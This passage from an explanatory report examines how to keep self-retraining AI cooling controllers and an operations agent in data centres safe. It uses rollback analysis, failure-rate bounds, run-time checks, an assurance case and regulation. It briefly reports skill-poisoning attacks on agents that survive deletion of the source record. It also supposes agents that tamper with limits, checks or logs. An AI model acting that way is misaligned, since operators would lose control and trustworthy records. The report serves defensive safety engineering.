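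The existing results on simple deletion are mostly discouraging. In SkillJack, an experiment the survey describes, 80.0% of attacks that worked through a learned skill still worked after the researchers deleted the record the skill came from. *When Evidence Changes* (2026) cites a test of five memory systems, none of which enforced the withdrawal of a record in every case. Two of them returned both the withdrawn record and its replacement and ranked the withdrawn one first, although one did so only with its default filter overridden.

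Repairing the skills themselves worked better in the study by Mao and colleagues, whose agents had saved unsafe skills from malicious tasks. According to Chen and colleagues, a method that rewrites or retires such skills cut the rate of harm in new sessions from 21.3% to 4.0% in two configurations. But success on harmless tasks in those sessions also fell, from 53.3% to 40.7%.

None of these experiments involved a cooling plant. A plant controller should be easier to correct in one respect, because engineers can retrain a small network completely. However, nobody seems to have published a trial of the whole sequence on working equipment.

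A claim of recovery also covers only the descendants that people found. Chen and colleagues want teams to report which descendants they repaired and tested, and which they couldn't reach. At the example site, the unreachable ones could include a supplier's model, if the supplier trains it on logs from several customers.

### What a rollback can't restore

Staff can restore weights, notes, rules and settings exactly if they kept a copy, but they can't restore the physical plant that way. If a faulty controller starts a chiller 12 times a day instead of twice for nine days (again, illustrative), it adds 90 starts, or 45 days' worth at the normal rate. Restoring the old controller stops the extra wear but doesn't reverse it, so staff have to record the starts and bring the next inspection forward.

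Some actions can be remedied but not fully reversed. For example, refilling a drained coolant loop can introduce air or dirt. Wang and colleagues make the same distinction for software agents. Their method repairs the agent's own state but can't undo irreversible effects outside it.

A backup restores data only up to the time it was made. If a training job saves its progress every four hours and stops three and a half hours after the last save, somebody has to pay to repeat three and a half hours of computing. The plant's raw logs also need backups, because the team can't rebuild a clean controller without them.

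Services can stay disrupted long after the fault that stopped them has ended. In the October 2025 outage at AWS, customers couldn't start new servers until about eight hours after the database errors had ended. Spare capacity elsewhere doesn't always protect customers. Tech Monitor reports that during the Tokyo overheating, a few customers had errors even though their applications ran across several of AWS's separate zones.

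## Judging whether the system is safe enough to run

Somebody has to decide that a learning agent is safe enough before it takes control of a data hall, and decide again every year that it stays in charge. A long run without accidents is far weaker evidence than it seems when the controller keeps changing, but it is the evidence people find most persuasive, because it is how they come to trust a boiler or a lift.

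### Thirty quiet years

Suppose the example site will accept at most one serious failure in ten years. A serious failure here means a cooling fault, caused by a learned controller, that stops a hall for more than an hour. (The target and the site's other figures are illustrative.)

If failures happen independently at a constant rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in T years is

e^(−λT)

This chance falls to 5% when λ = ln 20 / T, which is about 3/T. After T years without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/T, the rule of thumb used earlier. Bringing the bound down to 0.1 failures a year takes 30 years of operation with no failures, 47 years with one failure, or 63 years with two.

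A controller that retrains every day never gets near such a record, because its present version is at most a day old:

| Failure-free record of one version | Highest failure rate still consistent with it |
|---|---|
| One day | About 1,100 a year, or three a day |
| One month | 36 a year |
| One year | 3 a year |
| 30 years | 0.1 a year |

Nobody expects three failures a day. Engineers have other grounds for confidence, such as physics, test results and the behaviour of earlier versions. But their confidence has to rest almost entirely on those grounds, because the current version's record adds almost no evidence.

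A fast simulator could run 30 years of operation overnight for every new version, but this would measure only the failure rate in the simulator. The simulation can't reveal a sticking valve or a badly calibrated sensor unless somebody programmed one in.

### Pooling halls, sites and versions

Counting each hall separately doesn't lower the bound for the whole site. Ten halls collect 30 hall-years in three calendar years, which gives a bound of 0.1 failures per hall per year. Across ten halls, that is one failure a year for the site, which is ten times the target and the same bound that 3/T gives for the whole site after three years.

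Pooling different sites helps. If thirty similar sites run for a year without a serious failure, they give 30 site-years, and the bound on their average rate is 0.1 serious failures per site per year. But the average can hide a bad site. If one site would fail twice a year on average and the other 29 never, the group's average is only 0.07, and there is still a 14% chance that no site fails that year, which would falsely reassure the bad site's owner.

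Pooling also assumes that the sites fail independently. If a supplier sends the same faulty update to all 30, they fail together, so a year at 30 sites provides about as much evidence about that kind of fault as a year at one.

A third option is to pool the records of all the controllers that the same training procedure has produced. This works only if tomorrow's version has a similar risk to the earlier ones, which requires the training code, the kind of data and the plant to stay much the same. That assumption failed on 1 June, when a technician put a sensor in a cold bath. The operator could not have judged the risk of the version trained that night from the records of earlier versions, even if hundreds of them had been good.

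A version can also be replaced before conditions expose its faults. If a controller that would overheat a hall at 38 °C outdoors is installed on a mild day in March and replaced the next morning, its record will show no overheating.

### Resting the argument on the parts that stay fixed

A site can avoid most of this difficulty by making a different claim. It doesn't have to show that every version of the controller is safe if it can show that the equipment around the controller catches unsafe actions, and that equipment doesn't change each night. The expected number of serious failures a year is

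D × p + u

D is the number of times a year that the run-time check has to intervene. p is the chance that the check or the fallback controller fails each time, and u is the yearly rate of serious failures from hazards that the check doesn't cover.

The site can limit D by rule. It might allow 12 interventions a year across all ten halls and, after the twelfth, leave every hall on the fallback until the year ends. The site would then lose the learned controllers' energy savings, but the controllers couldn't raise D any further, however badly they had learned.

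With D at 12 and u set aside for the moment, the target of 0.1 requires p to be at most

0.1 / 12 ≈ 0.83%

By the same rule, 360 drills without a failure would show this. With a monthly drill in each hall, as suggested earlier, the site would need three years instead of 30. Because the drills test conventional equipment, the site can do much of the drilling before any learned controller takes over, and the results still hold after the controller is retrained.

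The argument depends heavily on how often the check intervenes. If the site allowed 120 interventions a year, p would have to be below 0.083%, and the drills would again take 30 years. Real interventions also count as trials, which might halve that time. On this argument, a controller that constantly relies on its check is therefore unsafe, even if the check has caught it every time.

The calculation depends on the drills resembling real interventions. If staff start each drill by pressing a switch, they test the fallback but not the monitor that is supposed to trigger it, so some drills should start with the water actually getting too warm. The calculation also pools data from the halls, so their valves and pumps have to behave alike, which engineers can check by timing them. When contractors replace the equipment, the count for the affected halls starts again.

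The learned controller then only has to save energy and seldom need the check, and both can be confirmed within weeks. The update tests no longer have to certify that a version is safe. They only have to screen out versions that would need frequent intervention, and if they fail, the cap on interventions takes the controller out of service.

### An assurance case for the ten halls

An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence for each claim, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For the example site, the stated use might be: "For the next 12 months, learned controllers may choose coolant supply setpoints in all ten halls, at loads up to 2,000 kW per hall, with at most one serious failure expected in ten years."

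Each claim needs an observation that would defeat it, which people should choose before they have a reason to explain it away.

| Claim | Evidence | Observation that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. If a hall stays within its limits, its servers don't overheat | Full-load tests at the edges of the limits, and traces by two separate teams | A chip slows down from heat while the hall is within every limit |
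| 2. The check and the fallback keep a hall within its limits, whatever the controller proposes | 360 drills, measured fallback times, separate sensors | The supply passes 27 °C in a drill, or the fallback takes longer than engineers assumed |
| 3. The chillers can support all ten halls in fallback at once | Calculated demand, and a test with three halls in hot weather | Warmer water in the test than in the calculation |
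| 4. No agent can alter the limits, the check, the fallback or the logs | Separate hardware and accounts, and a security tester's failed attempts | One successful change from any agent's account |
| 5. The controllers need the check at most 12 times a year | An automatic count that hands over at 12 | A thirteenth intervention, or a staged one that the counter misses |
| 6. Only tested updates take effect, and staff can undo them | A nightly comparison of running versions with the approval register, damaged updates as test cases, rollback drills | An unregistered version in control, or a damaged update that passes |
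| 7. Staff would notice harm that the limits don't cover | Independent readings of flow, chip temperature and wear, and a monthly sample of closed alarms | A customer reports a problem before the site's own monitoring finds it |

The safety argument depends mostly on Claim 2. If a drill fails and engineers can't find and repair the cause, the site needs about 570 drills in total, with no other failure, to reach the same bound. After most defeats, staff would switch the hall to the fallback while they investigate. Here the fallback is what failed, so they would have to reduce the hall's load and run its cooling by hand.

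Claims 1 and 7 have no such numbers to support them and rest on the judgement of engineers who know the plant, so an outside reviewer should spend most of the review on these two claims. Because the operator who writes the case usually wants to switch the system on, the reviewer should be someone whose job is to look for observations that would defeat a claim, and who loses nothing by finding one.

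The operations agent needs a separate safety case, because its mistakes vary too much for one drill to cover and a fallback controller can't restore a deleted file. The claims would concern access: that the agent can't reach the controls on the "never" list, that staff have reversed every action it may take alone and timed how long the reversal took, and that its memory can't grant it permissions. The case would need another review whenever the agent was given a new tool.

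### Hazards that no limit covers

The argument so far sets aside u, the rate of failures that the check was never built to catch. No number of drills can bound u. Only operating experience can, at 3/T, so this part of the risk still requires the 30 years of operation. For example, a check on supply temperature was not built to catch the hazard from the half-speed pump setting.

Sharma and Pursiainen object more generally that some risks can't be prepared for or prevented, and that surprise in a crisis is structural, so better AI won't remove it.

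The most useful partial reply is that a hall under conventional control also faces hazards that nobody has written down, and the site already accepts those. The assessment can therefore focus on how much risk a learning controller adds by trying unfamiliar settings. The operator can keep that added risk small by confining the controller to combinations of settings and loads that the old controller used for years, as Google did in part when it gave its system a narrower operating range. This reduces the savings. It also doesn't rule out new trouble from the order or speed of changes, so the budgets still have to limit those.

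Limits on outcomes such as chip temperature reduce the remaining risk further. Overheating usually destroys only work in progress, but the harm could be more serious if a hospital depended on the site's computers.

None of this gives a value for u, so the top claim has to be narrower than the site would like. The site can claim with reasonable confidence that failures from the listed hazards will happen less often than once in ten years, and then state separately what it has done about other hazards. The site's owner has to accept the remaining risk knowingly. Sharma and Pursiainen reach a similar position. They would accept more autonomy only where people can monitor the system, interrupt it and take control in time. They also don't think human judgement is a complete answer, since people under stress notice less and make more mistakes.

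### What functional-safety standards allow

Other industries have long attached safety claims to a simple protective system. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions, sets four safety integrity levels. For a function in continuous use, the weakest level allows fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour. The example site's target of one failure in ten years is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ an hour, which just misses that limit. Demonstrating the next level, 10⁻⁶ an hour, by operation alone would take about 340 years without a failure. The standard therefore relies heavily on how engineers specify, build and verify a system, a process that is hard to apply to a network that changes every night. The standard's 2010 edition lists using AI to correct faults as "not recommended" at the three higher levels.

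The standard is mainly about protecting people, but operators may also use it to specify systems that protect equipment, which could include a data hall's overheating protection.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, deals with AI more directly. It covers AI inside a safety function, AI as a tool for designing one and, most relevant here, conventional safety functions around equipment that AI controls. It also distinguishes AI that can affect a safety function indirectly from AI that can't affect it because engineers have separated the two. The example site's plant controllers are in the first group, because their bad choices increase how often the check has to act, which is D in the calculation above.

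A technical report gives information but contains no requirements, so nobody can comply with it. ISO and IEC have been working on a successor, TS 22440, intended to include requirements. Sharma and Pursiainen describe another ISO/IEC document from 2024, TS 8200, as focusing on controllability: whether people can observe an AI system, how control passes to them, and how engineers verify that transfer. An operator could use the headings in TS 8200 to plan handover drills.

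### The allied guidance on operational technology

The most specific official advice is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, published in December 2025. CISA, the US agency for cybersecurity and infrastructure, wrote it with the Australian Signals Directorate and other agencies from the United States, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is not legally binding, and it predates their guidance on agentic AI.

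CISA and its partners begin with a question that vendors seldom raise, whether an established technology would do the job. If an operator still wants AI, they advise:

- a mechanism that returns the process to conventional automation or manual control, with thresholds for using it;
- tests away from the live plant, moving on to realistic systems with real hardware attached;
- logs that record the AI's actions under an identity of its own;
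- contracts that oblige suppliers to explain their AI features and to report signs that the AI can act wrongly, and that let the operator switch features off;
- data pushed out of the plant's network, so that the AI has no permanent route in.

They say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because the models can invent plausible falsehoods. This warning applies to one entry in the example site's permission list, which lets the operations agent isolate a rack when two detectors report a leak. The site should change that entry, because a fixed-rule program can isolate the rack just as well and the agent can investigate afterwards.

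The advice is less restrictive for plant controllers. The agencies want operators to limit active control by AI without a person in the loop, and warn that problems can escalate before anybody notices them. They don't ban such control, however, and where AI changes control logic, they suggest using safety thresholds and separate sensors to bring a person in. A controller that moves a setpoint within an approved range, and needs a person to go beyond it, seems to follow the intent, though a strict reader could disagree.

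CISA and its partners say little in their guidance specifically about unreviewed learning. They list model drift as a risk and recommend updating models with new plant data, but they also recommend validating the models in simulation before deployment. An agent that retrains on the live plant and applies the changes immediately skips that validation. They also acknowledge that current international AI standards mostly address IT, so an auditor of a cooling controller has few criteria to apply.

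### NIST's unfinished work

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) may eventually supply some of these criteria. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) announces a profile for critical infrastructure that would adapt NIST's general AI risk framework to operators' needs. The profile is intended to cover predictable behaviour, explainability, graceful degradation (losing performance gradually instead of failing all at once) and fail-safe operation. Two of the examples resemble the plant controllers: optimisation systems that degrade gracefully and alert supervisors, and plant monitoring that detects when conditions leave the range in which engineers verified it. An operator could also use such monitoring to recognise when an assurance case no longer applies.

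The note is a plan and a call for contributions. Version 1.0 of the general framework is under revision, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page.

Two security drafts cover the surroundings. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026) extends a long-standing guide to building automation systems, the category to which a data centre's cooling controls usually belong, and is open for comment until 30 November. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* (2026) describes a separate draft on AI data centres. Despite its subject, that one concerns access, computing and storage for AI workloads. Both are voluntary for private operators, but Mondaq points out that NIST's earlier security publications ended up in procurement contracts. (Anyone searching for these documents should know that, after an executive order of 29 September 2026, NIST is replacing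 "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its communications.)

### Whether a cooling optimiser is a "safety component" in the EU

The European Union's AI Act is binding, but its strictest duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways a system can be classed as high-risk: through a product that already needs an outside safety assessment, or through the list of uses in Annex III of the Act. That list includes safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure.

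McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft, gives three conditions that must all hold for the infrastructure route. The provider must intend the system as a safety component, its use must concern the infrastructure's management and operation, and the organisation using it must be a "critical entity", a status that national governments assign under a separate directive. The same controller could therefore be high-risk in one data centre but not in another.

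The draft defines a safety component narrowly, as something that directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure. It excludes systems that only optimise performance, efficiency or cost. At a site that is a critical entity, this probably gives the following results:

| System | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Plant controller that saves energy behind a separate check | Probably not | It optimises, and other equipment protects the hall |
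| Learned controller that alone keeps the hall below its temperature limit | Arguably | It directly prevents damage |
| Operations agent that handles tickets and diagnoses slow jobs | Probably not | The draft puts trouble-ticket management outside the class |
| Operations agent that isolates racks during a leak | Probably | It limits physical damage |
| AI that controls the fire alarm in a cloud computing centre | Yes | The draft gives this example |

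A gas-industry example in the draft supports the reading in the top row. The draft excludes from the high-risk class a predictive-maintenance tool for pipelines where the existing safety systems keep working independently. Keeping independent safety systems therefore makes a learned controller easier to defend on engineering grounds and also tends to keep it out of the high-risk class. An operator who removed them to save money might also change the controller's legal status.

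These answers could change. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) state that they aren't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Act's own definition also covers components whose failure endangers people or property, and a court might apply those words to a controller that can overheat servers worth millions.

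The product route matters less for now. A chiller with a built-in learned controller is machinery, and the 2026 amendment removed machinery and its AI safety components from the directly applicable high-risk rules, according to Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*. The Commission has until August 2028 to write equivalent safeguards into the machinery law. The commentary criticises the change for leaving a gap in the meantime.

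The amendment also postponed the duties for high-risk systems. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. One reason for the delay was that technical standards were not ready. By October 2026, only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems had appeared, and it covered quality management.

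### Feedback loops and planned changes in the AI Act

Two provisions of the Act address high-risk systems that keep learning. Article 15 requires developers to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs, and to mitigate any such feedback loop. This wording fits a controller that trains on the results of its own choices, as BCOOLER did, although the drafters may have been thinking of unfair treatment of people. A provider could address the requirement by keeping a fixed reference version of the controller and running planned trials of rarely used settings.

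Under Article 43, a high-risk system normally needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Changes to a system that keeps learning don't count as substantial modifications if the provider had already determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The article doesn't specify how precise the description has to be. An inspector could check a list of which weights may change, on what data and after which tests, but a description such as "the controller will adapt to the plant" would make the exception meaningless. For critical infrastructure, the provider carries out the assessment without an outside body, so a vague description could go unchallenged until something went wrong.

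Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that the duties apply to a high-risk system already in service when they begin only if its design later changes significantly. A controller installed in 2026 might retrain hundreds of times after the duties begin in December 2027. Routine retraining with the same inputs and purpose is probably not a change of design. But the exception for planned changes doesn't clearly protect the system, because it never had a first assessment in which anyone could have planned them. A supplier would still do well to write a plan for these changes.

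Sharma and Pursiainen note that the human-oversight duties for high-risk systems include, where relevant, built-in constraints that the system can't override. If a controller does count as high-risk, these duties favour the arrangement that the assurance case relies on.

### Borrowing the medical regulator's change plans

The FDA's 2019 idea of approving planned changes in advance became US law in December 2022, when Congress gave the agency that power. Final guidance for AI-enabled devices followed in December 2024. A manufacturer submits a "predetermined change control plan" with its device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new submission, as long as it follows its own protocol and the device keeps its intended use.

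The plan has three parts, which an operator could adapt for the plant controllers:

| Part | What a device manufacturer provides | What the example site could write |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each specific change it plans | New weights for one hall's controller, with the same inputs, outputs and network design |
| Modification protocol | How it will collect data, retrain, test against set criteria and release each change | Corrected logs only, separate pass marks for heatwaves and generator starts, release in one hall at a time |
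| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of each change, and of the changes together | Effects on the shared chillers and on how often the run-time check steps in |

The main discipline transfers well to data centres. People set the pass marks before they see the results, and any change not listed in the plan goes back for a full review. A supplier that wants its controller to read a new sensor or control a new valve can't call that retraining. A site could put such a plan in its contract, which would also establish who or what approves each change, a detail missing from Phaidra's announcements.

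Notes and skills are harder to cover in a plan. A plan can authorise a type of note, such as "server out for repair, expires on the repair date", because engineers can describe and test it beforehand. It wouldn't be sensible to authorise "whatever script the operations agent finds useful", so new scripts need individual review even at a site with a good plan.

Medical testing methods are harder to apply to a cooling controller. Many medical devices only interpret an image or a signal, so a manufacturer can test a new version on stored cases whose correct answers doctors have already established. A cooling controller changes the plant, so the site needs a staged release as well as tests on stored cases, and that release takes weeks. A manufacturer can also test one version and send it to every hospital, whereas ten halls that retrain on their own data produce ten versions, each of which has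 to pass.

The largest difference is that the FDA reviews the plan before anyone relies on it, and can reject it. No regulator does this for a private cooling plant. An insurer or a large customer could fill part of that role by asking for the plan, the assurance case and the drill records before signing a contract. Either could lose money if a hall stopped, so it would have a reason to read them carefully. It would also need engineers who understand cooling plants, and the right to reject the plan.
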